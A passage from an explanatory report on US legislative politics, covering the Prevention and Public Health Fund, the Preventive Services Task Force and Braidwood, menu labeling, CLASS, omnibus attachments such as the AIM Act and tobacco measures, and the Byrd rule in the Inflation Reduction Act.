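Public-health agencies depend on annual appropriations, and their advocates had long wanted funding that Congress did not have to renew each year. The Senate health committee first proposed $80 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024). The final law provided $15 billion for the Fund. This was mandatory spending, which the Act itself appropriated every year with no end date. Payments would start at $500 million in fiscal year 2010 and reach $2 billion a year from 2015. Supporters hoped the Fund would shift American health care towards wellness and slow the growth of costs, according to Health Affairs' *The Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2012).

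The Fund has never received $2 billion in a year. It got the promised amount only in its first three years, and five later laws reduced its payments. The table compares the Fund's payment schedule before and after each law.

| Law | What else it did | Net cut to the Fund |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Extended a payroll tax cut | $6.25 billion |
| December 2016 | Paid for medical research and changed drug approval | $3.5 billion |
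| December 2017 | Extended government funding and children's health insurance for a short time | $0.75 billion |
| February 2018 | Set a two-year budget deal | $1.35 billion |
| December 2022 | Funded the government for the year | $1.1 billion |

*Promoting Prevention Through the Affordable Care Act* puts the 2012 cut at $5 billion over ten years, but the yearly reductions add up to $6.25 billion. Public Health Post's *Public Health Without Public Funds* gives the same 2018 figure as the table. Altogether, Congress cancelled $12.95 billion, or 37 percent, of the $35 billion it had promised for 2010 to 2029. Under current law, the Fund's annual payment will first reach $2 billion in 2030, fifteen years later than planned.

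The Fund was a convenient target because Congress counts a cancelled future payment as a saving, even though no programme loses money right away. Sponsors of a costly bill often look for such savings, called offsets, to make the bill appear to pay for itself. The law of December 2017, for example, took nothing from the Fund in 2018, but it took $100 million from 2019, $200 million from each of 2020 and 2021, and $250 million from 2022. Five public-health organisations called the cut "a serious mistake" in a joint statement, Public Health Institute's *Leading Public Health Groups* (2017). Their position was awkward because the bill they objected to paid for children's health insurance and community clinics.

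The February 2018 law returned $400 million to the Fund over three years, but took away $1.75 billion over the following six.

The Obama administration also diverted $454 million in 2013, almost half of that year's payment, to enrolling people in the Act's new insurance plans. The health department argued that insured people were more likely to get screening and other preventive care. Both supporters and opponents of the Fund objected, and from 2014 Congress allocated the money itself. It ended the Community Transformation grants, one of the new kinds of prevention the Act had introduced. These grants had received $226 million in 2012 for local projects such as safer pavements and better access to fresh food.

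Most of the Fund's money now supports established programmes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public-health agency. In 2023 the Fund paid for 61 percent of the CDC's immunisation programme and 51 percent of its tobacco-prevention work. Trust for America's Health's *The Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2025), an advocacy document, credits anti-tobacco media campaigns with preventing 129,000 early deaths. However, Congress might have paid for the programmes the Fund supports anyway, so their benefits are not necessarily due to the Fund.

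The CDC's budget gives some reason to think that money from the Fund replaced ordinary appropriations. After adjusting for inflation, the agency's core public-health budget did not exceed its 2010 level at any time through 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026), the Fund's contribution to the CDC rose by $212 million in 2026 because the Fund's scheduled payment had increased, while Congress cut the agency's ordinary appropriation by $232 million. This does not prove that the Fund added nothing, since Congress might have made the same cut without it and left the CDC worse off.

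The Fund's payment for 2026 is $1.525 billion, less $87 million in automatic budget cuts. The CDC receives $1.398 billion of it, about 15 percent of the agency's core budget. President Trump's budget for 2027 proposes abolishing the Fund. If Congress agreed, it would have to replace the money or accept cuts to programmes that existed long before 2010. This may help to protect the Fund even if it has added little.

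### Free preventive care

The Act requires most health insurers and employers' health plans to cover certain preventive services at no charge to patients. Congress tied this requirement to the recommendations of several expert bodies rather than listing the services in the Act. One of these bodies is the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 unpaid medical experts that had existed since 1984 and had only given advice before the Act.

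The Task Force reviews the evidence on a service, publishes a draft recommendation for comment and votes on a grade. A grade of A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit, and a B means at least moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. Insurers must start covering services with either grade after at least a year. More than 40 services have qualified, including screening for several cancers, statins to prevent heart disease, and nicotine patches.

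This arrangement lets required coverage change with the scientific evidence without a new vote in Congress. It also gives whoever controls the panel influence over what insurers must pay for. Congress tried to insulate the members by providing that they "shall be independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure", but that wording gave opponents of the mandate a legal argument.

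Braidwood Management, a health and wellness business that insures about 70 employees, challenged the mandate along with other employers and individuals. Under the Constitution, the President must nominate the most senior federal officers and the Senate must confirm them. A department head can appoint lower-ranking officers if someone more senior supervises them. The challengers argued that members of an independent panel had no such supervisor, so the health secretary could not validly appoint them. A federal district court and the Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed.

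The Biden and Trump administrations both defended the appointments, which required them to show that the panel was not very independent. The Supreme Court accepted their argument 6–3 in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, relied on the secretary's powers to dismiss members at will and to block a recommendation before it binds insurers. He thought Congress had used "independent" mainly to mean free from undue influence by the members' own hospitals, universities and professional associations.

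The ruling kept the coverage requirement (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements*, 2025). It also confirmed that a secretary who disliked the panel's work could replace the members who vote on its ratings or stop new recommendations from taking effect. The secretary cannot, however, force the panel to award an A or B rating.

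Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has since used the power to remove members. In May 2026 he dismissed the panel's chair, John Wong, and vice chair, Esa Davis. Luhby (2026), in *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul*, reported that half of the 16 seats were then empty and that the panel had not met for more than a year. Kennedy wrote in his letters that he was acting to avoid "uncertainty that could jeopardize the validity of future Task Force actions", but he did not explain the danger. According to HealthDay's *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force* (2026), officials invited Wong and Davis to reapply and told them that the Biden administration had appointed them "prematurely".

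Wong and a previous chair, Michael Silverstein, also accused the administration of stopping the panel from publishing a recommendation that endorsed self-testing for cervical cancer as an alternative to the Pap smear. Silverstein compared the changes to Kennedy's overhaul of the government's vaccine committee, but "in slow motion".

Becker's ASC's *What's going on with the USPSTF?* (2026) reports that Kennedy has called the panel "lackadaisical and negligent" and promised more frequent meetings. A group of doctors and scientists who work on heart-attack prevention had also complained in January that the panel's recommendations lagged far behind the science. In September Kennedy appointed eight new members, half of the panel's full membership, according to KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*.

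Existing grades stay in effect even if the panel does not meet, so patients can keep the free services they already have. But the panel cannot add services or revise grades until it meets. The appointments could allow meetings to resume, and the reconstituted panel could then recommend more services or downgrade some of the current ones.

### Calorie labels on menus

The menu provision requires restaurant chains with at least 20 outlets to show calories on menus and menu boards and to provide fuller nutrition information on request. New York City and California had already adopted their own rules, and the restaurant industry's main trade association supported a national standard. In return, the Act barred states and cities from imposing different labels on the chains it covered, though the rules this preemption displaced were broadly similar to the federal one.

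The FDA first had to write detailed regulations for calorie labels on menus, which it completed in late 2014. It gave businesses until December 2015 to comply. The regulations also covered prepared food in supermarkets, convenience stores and cinemas, whose owners had not agreed to the original bargain. Pizza chains complained that they sold too many combinations of toppings to label sensibly. The FDA postponed the deadline by a year, and Congress delayed it again in an annual spending law. In May 2017, just before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration put it off for another year. The House twice passed bills to loosen the requirements, but the Senate did not take them up. Chains had to comply from May 2018.

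Calorie labels appear to have a small effect on what customers buy. Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen found that calories per purchase at Starbucks fell by 6 percent after New York City introduced labels in 2008. Petimar and colleagues (BMJ, 2019) found that calories per purchase at a fast-food franchise in the southern United States initially fell by 60, or 4 percent, but that the reduction shrank over the following year. A 2025 Cochrane review of studies from several countries put the average reduction at 1.8 percent, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal.

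Restaurants may also change what they sell. In 2021 Grummon and colleagues found that new items on large chains' menus had about 113 fewer calories on average after the national rule took effect, while existing items changed little. But the chains may have had other reasons to introduce lighter dishes. Although the provision survived and was eventually enforced, it did only modest good.

### The CLASS programme

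Edward Kennedy had championed the Community Living Assistance Services and Supports programme, or CLASS, for years before his death in 2009. Workers would pay monthly premiums, usually through their employer. After at least five years of payments, those who became disabled could claim a cash benefit averaging at least $50 a day to pay for help at home or in an institution.

Joining was voluntary, and the programme could not turn workers away because of poor health. It could charge students and very poor workers only a token premium. Premiums had to cover the whole cost, because the Act allowed no taxpayer money for benefits.

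These rules encouraged adverse selection, in which the people most likely to claim are also the most likely to join. Suppose 1,000 people join and 20 of them are claiming $50 a day. Benefits cost $365,000 a year, or about $30 a month for each member. If 500 healthy members leave because of the cost, the same 20 claims cost the remaining members about $61 a month each. More healthy people then have a reason to leave, and premiums rise again.

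Actuaries had raised this problem before the law passed. But the programme looked attractive in the ten-year budget estimates, because it would collect premiums for five years before it paid any benefits. The Congressional Budget Office expected the health legislation to reduce deficits by $143 billion over the decade, and attributed about $70 billion of that to CLASS. Much of that apparent saving was money the programme would later owe its members.

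Senator Judd Gregg persuaded the Senate health committee to bar the health secretary from starting the programme without showing that it would stay solvent for 75 years. In October 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, Obama's health secretary, told Congress that she saw no viable way to meet that requirement. Her department had considered stricter versions of the programme, but the changes most likely to keep it solvent were hard to reconcile with the statute.

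The Congressional Budget Office then stopped counting the expected premiums, so repeal no longer appeared to increase the deficit. Congress repealed CLASS in January 2013, in the tax deal that ended the "fiscal cliff" dispute, and set up a commission on long-term care in its place. No one lost benefits, because the programme had never enrolled anyone.

### Why some provisions lasted better

Cutting the Fund freed money that sponsors could spend on something else. Repealing menu labels or the duty on insurers would have freed little or none, so negotiators looking for offsets had less reason to touch them. Budget procedure also made the Fund easier to cut. When Republicans tried to repeal much of the Act through reconciliation in 2017, they could include the Fund because it was federal spending. Rules for private firms were harder to include because opponents could challenge them under the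 Byrd rule.

Patients would also notice if a free colonoscopy started to cost them hundreds of dollars, but few people would know that a cut to the Fund had left their health department with fewer staff. A visible benefit gives people something specific to defend, though Congress can still cut it back, as it did with the Inflation Reduction Act's climate credits in 2025.

Reliance on an agency created a different weakness. The menu rule and CLASS both needed further decisions before they could start. The FDA was eventually able to write workable rules for restaurants, but Sebelius could not meet the solvency test within the terms of the CLASS statute. The preventive-services mandate took effect quickly because the Task Force already existed, but its dependence on the Task Force became a problem when a secretary who distrusted that body took office.

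### Inherited enemies and shelter

A measure inside a contested law can gain opponents who have no particular objection to the measure itself. The clearest evidence is the lawsuits over the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy insurance, which also put the Act's menu-labeling and prevention measures at risk. When the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 2012, four dissenting justices would have struck down the entire Act. They used menu labels as an example of a provision that could work by itself but that Congress might not have passed independently. In 2018 a Texas judge ruled that the whole Act was invalid, but the Supreme Court threw out the case in 2021.

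The repeal campaign similarly threatened the Fund. The House voted to abolish it in April 2011 and passed a broader repeal bill in 2017 that would also have ended it. The Senate's attempt failed 49 to 51, with John McCain among the three Republicans who voted no.

But hostility to the Affordable Care Act as a whole does not explain most of the damage to these provisions. Obama signed the two largest cuts to the Fund, and his administration diverted money from it in 2013. The health secretary who abandoned CLASS supported the Act. The menu rule's main opponents were food businesses that disliked its requirements, and much of the delay came while Obama was President. In *Braidwood*, the challengers objected to the preventive-care mandate itself, and an administration hostile to the Act defended the mandate in court.

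The evidence that the Act protected its provisions from complete repeal is stronger. Repealing the main parts of the Act would have taken insurance away from many people, which made repeal politically risky and probably helped the Fund survive in 2017. Before then, Obama's veto power had protected it. A separate prevention fund might have attracted less opposition, but fewer people would have had a strong reason to save it.

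That protection depended on opponents attacking the Act as a whole. It did little for the Fund when members of both parties wanted to offset the cost of popular bills, and it did not save CLASS once the administration had given up on the program. Legislators could support cutting the Fund and repealing CLASS without voting to take away anyone's insurance.

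## Which health and climate measures get through in year-end spending bills?

The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act became law in December 2020 inside a 5,593-page spending bill. Far fewer voters would have recognised it than the Affordable Care Act, which most had heard of by the time it passed. Scientific American's *Congress Passes Major Climate Legislation in Year-End Omnibus* (2020) called the AIM Act the most significant action Congress had taken on climate change in years.

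### How leaders assemble an omnibus

An omnibus may carry all twelve annual appropriations bills or only some, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Omnibus Appropriations* (2024). If Congress misses the deadline, many federal agencies have to close, so even members who dislike parts of the bill have a strong reason to vote for it, which makes the bill attractive to sponsors of unrelated measures. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *House votes to pass spending bill* called the 2019 package a "must-pass legislative locomotive".

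Leaders usually want agreement from the chair and the senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber before they attach a measure. None of them has a formal veto, but one determined objection is often enough to keep a measure out, because negotiators face a deadline and dropping a disputed attachment is easier than reopening the spending deal.

In a letter published by Senator Collins's office, senators asked for the 2022 omnibus to include a clause on synthetic nicotine. They said they had already worked on legislation with both parties' leaders on the Senate health committee and with the FDA. Two of those leaders, Patty Murray and Richard Burr, were among the four members who got the clause into the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Synthetic Nicotine Set for FDA Regulation Under Budget Deal*.

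Other members get one vote on the whole bill, often soon after they first see it. According to a critical article in The Washington Times (2020), the 2019 text came out less than 24 hours before the House voted. Negotiators also remove some attached provisions. An older Congressional Research Service list covers dozens of policy provisions in 13 omnibus acts, and more than a dozen others that negotiators dropped from three of those acts.

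### The refrigerant bill

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs, do not deplete the ozone layer, but most of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The EPA tried to restrict them under the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not let the agency make companies replace chemicals that do not deplete ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2026). The Obama administration had negotiated the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to phase down HFCs worldwide, but President Trump did not send it to the Senate.

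Honeywell, Chemours and other American companies made substitutes for HFCs and hoped to lead the world market for them. At home they faced a growing patchwork of state rules and no national limit. In November 2019 Senators Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill to phase down HFCs. Environmental groups recruited Democrats to support it, and industry recruited Republicans. At a January hearing (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2020), a supporter said "we are not proposing a ban" and warned that China could take American export markets.

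Carper and Kennedy offered the bill as an amendment to a large energy bill in March 2020, and the dispute over it stalled the energy bill too. John Barrasso, the Wyoming Republican who chaired the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, wanted federal law to override state limits on HFCs and to protect users who had no substitute. The committee then collected comments from companies and other interested groups, according to its *Phasing Down HFCs*. Barrasso reached a deal with the sponsors in September, which allowed the bill to go into the December omnibus.

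### The preemption compromise

Some companies supported Senator Barrasso's push to preempt state HFC rules. Others cared more about getting a strong federal programme, and argued from experience with CFCs that states regulate when the federal government does nothing and defer to it once it acts. This account comes from *Bipartisan HFC Bill Gets Socially-Distanced Senate Hearing*, published by NRDC, an environmental group that thought preemption unnecessary.

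A clause in the U.S. Code's *American innovation and manufacturing* (2020) settled the dispute. It barred states for five years from restricting HFCs in six uses: asthma inhalers, defence sprays, certain foams for boats and trailers, semiconductor manufacturing, mission-critical military equipment and aerospace fire suppression. The bar lasts up to five more years for any use that the EPA finds still lacks an adequate substitute and supply. In August 2025 the EPA extended priority access to HFCs for specific uses, which also extends the bar on state limits for those uses. States can still regulate air conditioning, which disappointed a contractors' association quoted in ACHR News' *Congress Approves HFC Phasedown Plan in Omnibus Bill*.

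The Act also guarantees the six uses all the HFC allowances they need before the EPA divides up the rest. These allowances come out of the national cap, so they leave fewer for other HFC users without adding to climate harm. The same was true of most of the extra sulphur allowances in 1990. Other HFC users lose little. *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, by government lawyers Sauer, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), puts the six uses' share of the latest consumption allowances at 5.9 percent.

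Barrasso told the Senate that bear-spray and defence manufacturers in Wyoming could keep using HFCs. He had demanded preemption partly because he was worried about particular products, and the sponsors could address that worry without displacing most state rules.

The September deal also limited the EPA's power to speed up the phase-down. The agency can act only on a petition, and no faster limit could take effect before 2025. It also cannot set a limit below what companies consumed the year before, so it can lock in cuts companies have already made but cannot force further cuts ahead of schedule. *Summary Barrasso-Carper-Kennedy Amendment* (2020), by the equipment makers' trade association AHRI, gives the example of a schedule that allows 30 percent of the baseline when companies are using 25 percent. The EPA could lower the limit to 25 percent but no further.

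### How the phase-down works

The Act caps both production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The baseline is the average for 2011 to 2013, plus an amount based on 1989 levels of older refrigerants. The cap was 90 percent of that baseline through 2023 and is 60 percent from 2024 to 2028. It falls to 30 percent in 2029, 20 percent in 2034 and 15 percent in 2036.

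Companies need allowances to produce or import HFCs, and stronger greenhouse gases require more allowances per ton. Each gas has an "exchange value" that reflects how much it warms the climate relative to carbon dioxide, although the words "climate" and "warming" do not appear in the Act. The value is 1,430 for HFC-134a and 675 for HFC-32, so the allowances for one ton of HFC-134a would cover about 2.1 tons of HFC-32.

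The EPA estimated that the Act would prevent emissions equal to 4.6 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide through 2050, or nearly three years of emissions from American power plants at 2019 levels. It put the net benefits at more than $272 billion. Supporters also often cited half a degree Celsius of avoided warming, which is a high estimate of what all countries' cuts under the Kigali Amendment could together achieve by 2100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydrofluorocarbon Phasedown* (2021).

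Trump, who had called climate change a hoax, signed the omnibus even though a former member of his EPA transition team urged him to veto the whole bill over "climate communism". The Senate ratified the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 to 27, which suggests that the AIM Act might have passed by itself if leaders had given it floor time. By then, though, companies already had to follow the schedule, so ratification added little to their obligations.

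### The AIM Act in court and at the EPA

The main constitutional challenge came from a small Georgia company, Choice Refrigerants. It argued that Congress had handed legislative power to the EPA by letting the agency decide which companies would get allowances. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). The judges found that the EPA's discretion was limited because Congress had modelled the Act on earlier cap-and-trade programmes. They also thought that the phase-down could not continue without the allowance allocation system, so a win for the company might have ended the whole programme.

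Two industry associations intervened in the case on the EPA's side. Twenty-one states then urged the Supreme Court to hear the company's appeal, as Kurt (2026) reports in *21 States, Other Prominent Parties, File SCOTUS Briefs in ‘Choice Refrigerants’ Case*. The Trump administration defended the Act, and the Court declined the case on 22 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026). In 2023, the D.C. Circuit had struck down only a smaller part of the programme, the EPA's rules on transporting and tracking HFCs.

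The same administration weakened another part of the programme. In 2023 the EPA restricted HFCs in particular products, such as air conditioners and shop refrigerators. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency extended the deadlines and loosened the limits on 26 May 2026, arguing that this was necessary to address rising prices. The EPA (2026) maintains it still meets every duty Congress gave it under the Act.

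That is possible because the Act requires the EPA to keep total production and consumption under the cap ("shall") but only allows it to restrict particular uses ("may"). Congress set the cap's numbers in the Act and left the product rules to the agency, and only the product rules have changed. While the cap holds, looser product rules should affect the price of HFCs more than the total supply.

### Tobacco, nicotine and pandemics

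In December 2019 Congress raised the national age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia had already set their own age at 21, according to *Congress sends Trump plan to raise minimum tobacco purchase age to 21* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2019). Mitch McConnell of Kentucky and Tim Kaine of Virginia, both senators from tobacco states, had introduced a bill to raise the national age earlier that year. McConnell used his positions as Senate majority leader and member of the Appropriations Committee to get the bill into the spending agreement, according to *McConnell/Kaine Bill to Raise Tobacco Purchase Age to 21* (Senate Republican Leader's office, 2019).

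The largest cigarette makers, Altria and Reynolds American, and the e-cigarette company Juul supported raising the minimum age for tobacco to 21 (KFF Health News, *Senate Sends Sweeping Spending Bill With Tobacco Age Ban, Gun Violence Funding*). Their support made some health advocates suspicious. In *Congress raises minimum age for tobacco use to 21*, Glantz (2019) recalled fearing that companies would back weak age laws as an excuse to avoid flavour bans, smoke-free laws and taxes. He welcomed the final text and credited health advocates and their allies in Congress with improving it.

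Negotiators left major legislation on surprise medical bills out of the same package, but Congress passed a law on the subject a year later, in the omnibus that also included the AIM Act.

The clause on synthetic nicotine passed faster. The 2009 tobacco law covered products made or derived from tobacco, so e-cigarette makers such as Puff Bar could avoid it by using laboratory-made nicotine. On 14 December 2021 Robert Califf, the nominee to head the FDA, told senators he would work to close the loophole, and a bill to do so appeared the next day, according to *Synthetic Nicotine Products Now Regulated by FDA* (CStore Decisions, 2022). President Biden signed the omnibus containing the new definition on 15 March 2022. The clause could pass in three months because it only added products "containing nicotine from any source" to a system the FDA already ran. Manufacturers had until 14 May to apply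 for permission to keep selling existing products, Vaping360 (2022) reported.

The PREVENT Pandemics Act was a much larger measure. Sekar's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (2023) calls it the first set of broad reforms to pandemic policy after COVID-19 began. Murray and Burr, who led the two parties on the Senate health committee, wrote it together. Their committee adopted eight amendments and approved the bill 20 to 2 in March 2022, with Rand Paul and Mike Braun opposed, according to Foley & Lardner's *What to Know About PREVENT Pandemics Act Following March 15 Committee Markup* (2022).

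Nine months later, the bill supplied most of the pandemic provisions in the year-end omnibus. Appropriators introduced the omnibus on 20 December, and both chambers had passed it by the 23rd, according to AAMC's *Pandemic Preparedness Measures Passed* (2022). The House passed it narrowly, 225 to 201. Most of the opposition was probably to the $1.7 trillion in spending, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the pandemic provisions had.

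### The collapse of December 2024

In December 2024, leaders of both parties in both chambers agreed on a temporary spending bill of more than 1,500 pages. Its health section would have renewed the main pandemic-preparedness law, extended Medicare's coverage of remote appointments for two years, and regulated pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate between drug makers and insurers (Axios, 2024). Other sections would have made it a crime to publish deepfake "revenge porn" and restricted American investment in China (Fortune, 2024).

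Elon Musk spent 18 December attacking the bill on social media and threatening Republicans who supported it, and Trump, then President-elect, told them to oppose it. Musk also amplified misinformation about the pandemic provisions, according to The Hill's *House GOP drops PBM reforms in scaled-down spending bill*. Two days later the House passed a much shorter bill 366 to 34, and the Senate then approved it 85 to 11, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Spending Patch Averts Shutdown, Has No PBM Measures* (2024).

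The shorter bill extended remote appointments and some preparedness powers only until March 2025. Writing on behalf of state health officials, ASTHO lamented in *December* (2024) that the bill did not renew grant programmes for hospital and local emergency preparedness. A programme that rewarded companies for developing drugs for rare diseases began to wind down. Congress later passed some of the dropped measures in other bills. It passed the deepfake measure on its own as the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, and included reforms of pharmacy benefit managers in a spending law in February 2026.

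The package collapsed even though its health measures were well prepared. Nearly every committee with jurisdiction over health care had drafted legislation on pharmacy benefit managers, and both parties had long supported the pandemic law. Preparation can get a measure into a package, but it does little to protect the package when opponents attack its size. Congress felt it had to do only one thing, fund the government, and it could do that without the added measures.

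### What low salience buys and what it costs

An omnibus reduces the number of people sponsors have to persuade. Republicans could help pass the AIM Act without casting a separate vote for a climate law, and opponents had little time to organise against it. But an omnibus also gives each negotiator a lot of leverage. Barrasso obtained six guaranteed uses and a preemption clause in return for his consent, while most senators had no chance to amend the deal.

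Measures attached to spending bills often come with little money. The AIM Act authorized $5 million a year for three years to help small businesses buy recycling equipment, but only if Congress appropriated it separately. The Washington Times (2022) reported that on the day the PREVENT bill cleared committee, the White House accused Congress of providing too little emergency money for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The omnibus that later enacted the bill also cut the Prevention and Public Health Fund. All four successful measures in 2019–22 mainly created rules or powers, which add little to the cost of a spending deal. By contrast, a budget objection stopped the McCain tobacco bill.

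Speed also gives opponents a fair complaint about legitimacy. Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the AIM Act, said its backers must be hoping that Americans "celebrating the holidays don't notice" who would profit from it. Reason's *Congress Seems Poised To Let the FDA Ban E-Cigarettes Containing Synthetic Nicotine* objected to a fast-tracked spending bill that redefined tobacco to include products with no tobacco in them. The complaint is weaker against the AIM Act, because the bill had been public for 13 months and both chambers had held hearings. Sauer and colleagues later cited the January 2020 House hearing when they defended the Act before the Supreme Court.

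A law that few voters know about depends on organised interests to defend it. For the AIM Act, these included manufacturers that had already invested in substitutes. Their associations defended the allowance system in court, and industry groups warned in 2025 that retreating from the product rules could cause chaos (Turpin, 2025, *EPA's Refrigerant Rule Under Pressure*). But other regulated companies had petitioned for changes to those rules, and the EPA cited petitions and comments from industry when it relaxed them.

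## What did the budget rules do to climate policy in the Inflation Reduction Act?

The refrigerant phase-down of 2020 passed with votes from both parties. The Inflation Reduction Act, the much larger climate law of August 2022, got no Republican votes in either chamber. Democrats held only 50 Senate seats, so they used reconciliation, which the Senate had voted in 2009 not to use for cap-and-trade. Reconciliation limited them to measures that worked through federal taxing and spending.

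### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Reconciliation starts with a budget resolution, in which both chambers instruct particular committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. Each committee writes its part, and the budget committee joins the parts into one bill. Senate debate is limited to 20 hours, so nobody needs to invoke cloture to end it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2025), Congress has used the procedure to change benefit programmes, balance the budget and cut taxes.

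In the early 1980s committees began adding unrelated measures to these bills because the bills were hard to block. In October 1985 Robert Byrd complained that one bill contained 122 extraneous items. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to adopt his rule against such items, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2016) recounts.

A provision breaks the Byrd rule if it fails any of six tests. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025), which also supplies the examples.

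| A provision is extraneous if it | Example |
|---|---|
| Changes neither spending nor revenue, nor the terms on which the government spends or collects money | Short titles and statements of policy |
| Adds to the deficit when its committee has missed its budget target | Medicaid spending in a 1996 welfare bill |
| Falls outside its committee's jurisdiction | A gun-control amendment to a 2015 health bill |
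| Has budget effects that are "merely incidental" to its other effects | A $15 minimum wage in 2021 |
| Adds to deficits after the years the bill covers, without an offset in the same part of the bill | An amendment to end some tax rises early in 2003 |
| Changes Social Security's pension or disability programmes | New rules on Social Security numbers in 2015 |

The Senate applies the rule only if a senator objects to particular words. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, those words come out and the rest of the bill continues. Supporters need 60 votes to keep them in, the same number needed to end a filibuster. Between 1985 and 2016 the Senate upheld 60 of 70 objections, at least in part.

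### When is a budget effect "merely incidental"?

Most of the hard cases involve the fourth test, which compares a provision's effect on the budget with its other effects. A provision can fail this test even if its budget effect is large. The Congressional Budget Office expected the proposed 2021 minimum-wage increase to add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years, but the increase would also have directly affected the pay of 17 million workers.

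Senators usually settle these disputes before the bill reaches the floor, in a process called the "Byrd bath". Staff who support a provision try to convince the parliamentarian that it is mainly about money, and opposing staff argue that the money is a pretext. After the parliamentarian gives advice, the drafters can rewrite the provision and ask again. Withdrawing a doubtful provision creates no formal precedent, so later drafters have few published decisions to guide them.

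The Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance shows how much wording can matter. In 2015 House Republicans passed a reconciliation bill that would have repealed the requirement. The parliamentarian advised that repeal failed the test, even though repealing both the requirement and a similar duty on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The requirement covered 270 million people, and its main purpose was to change their behaviour. For the same reason, Democrats had been unable to use reconciliation to create it in 2009.

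Senate Republicans instead kept the requirement and cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero. The parliamentarian allowed this because penalties are "inherently budgetary", although some argued that this amounted to repeal. President Obama vetoed the bill, but Congress set the penalty for individuals to zero in 2017. Drafters who want to change behaviour through reconciliation therefore have a reason to write a payment or a charge rather than an order.

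They can also attach conditions to money, as long as the conditions affect who gets it or how much each recipient gets. In 2025 Republican senators tried to make a pause on state AI laws one of these conditions.

### From a clean-electricity standard to a payment programme

Many Democrats wanted a national clean-electricity standard, which would have required utilities to get a rising share of their power from clean sources. Utilities and their customers would have paid nearly all of the cost, so the standard would have had almost no effect on the federal budget.

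In 2021 Democrats redrafted the idea as the Clean Electricity Performance Program. Lawson (2021), in *The Clean Electricity Performance Program (CEPP)*, describes the version that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved. Each utility would have had to raise its share of clean electricity by four percentage points a year from 2023 to 2030. The government would have paid utilities that met the target $150 for each megawatt-hour of new clean power beyond the first 1.5 points of growth, and charged those that missed it $40 for each megawatt-hour they fell short.

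Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, half of them clean. In any year after the first, which had slightly different terms, raising the clean share to 54 percent would earn it a grant of $150 for each of 250,000 megawatt-hours, or $37.5 million. If it reached only 53 percent, it would get no grant and would owe $40 for each of 100,000 megawatt-hours, or $4 million. The last percentage point would therefore be worth $41.5 million, mostly from the grant. A utility that expected to fall just short could ask for a delay of up to two years, and the government would then judge its progress over the whole period.

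Utilities would have had to spend the grants for their customers' benefit and could not have passed the charges on to them. The programme would have moved much of the cost of clean power to federal taxpayers, and press reports put its effect on the deficit at $150 billion over ten years. That expense strengthened its supporters' case that the programme complied with the Byrd rule. Third Way, a centre-left think tank that backed the programme, made this argument in a memo, *Don't Call it a Standard*.

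The payment programme would have guaranteed less than a standard, because a utility could pay the charge if clean power cost too much or it could not get permission to build. The programme also risked paying utilities for plans they already had. State targets and utilities' own goals comparable to the programme's covered 69 percent of electricity sales, although few were due to be met by 2030.

Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia who chaired the Senate Energy Committee, objected that taxpayers should not pay companies to do what they were already doing. This was only partly fair, because the national clean share of electricity had been rising by about one percentage point a year and the programme required four. But his state depended on coal, and Democrats could not pass the bill without his vote. They dropped the programme in October 2021, before the Senate had to decide whether it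 met the Byrd rule.

Tax credits for clean power stayed in the bill. Such credits fit easily into a budget bill and do not penalise a utility that keeps burning coal. Senator Carper, who had sponsored the refrigerant bill, described the final law's electricity credit as the first to be neutral between technologies (Congressional Record, 2022).

### Manchin and the 2022 negotiation

The House passed the wider package, called Build Back Better, by 220 to 213 on 19 November 2021, according to *House Report 117-690*. It combined climate measures with childcare, paid leave and other social programmes. On 19 December Manchin said he could not vote for it, citing inflation and the national debt. Under reconciliation, Democrats needed only a simple majority rather than 60 votes, but the Senate was evenly divided, so any one Democratic senator could block the bill.

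Manchin and Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, resumed talks on a smaller bill in 2022. On 13 July the government reported that consumer prices had risen 9.1 percent in the year to June, the fastest increase in about forty years. Manchin told Schumer he would not agree to climate spending or tax increases until he saw the next month's inflation figures, and the talks appeared to be over.

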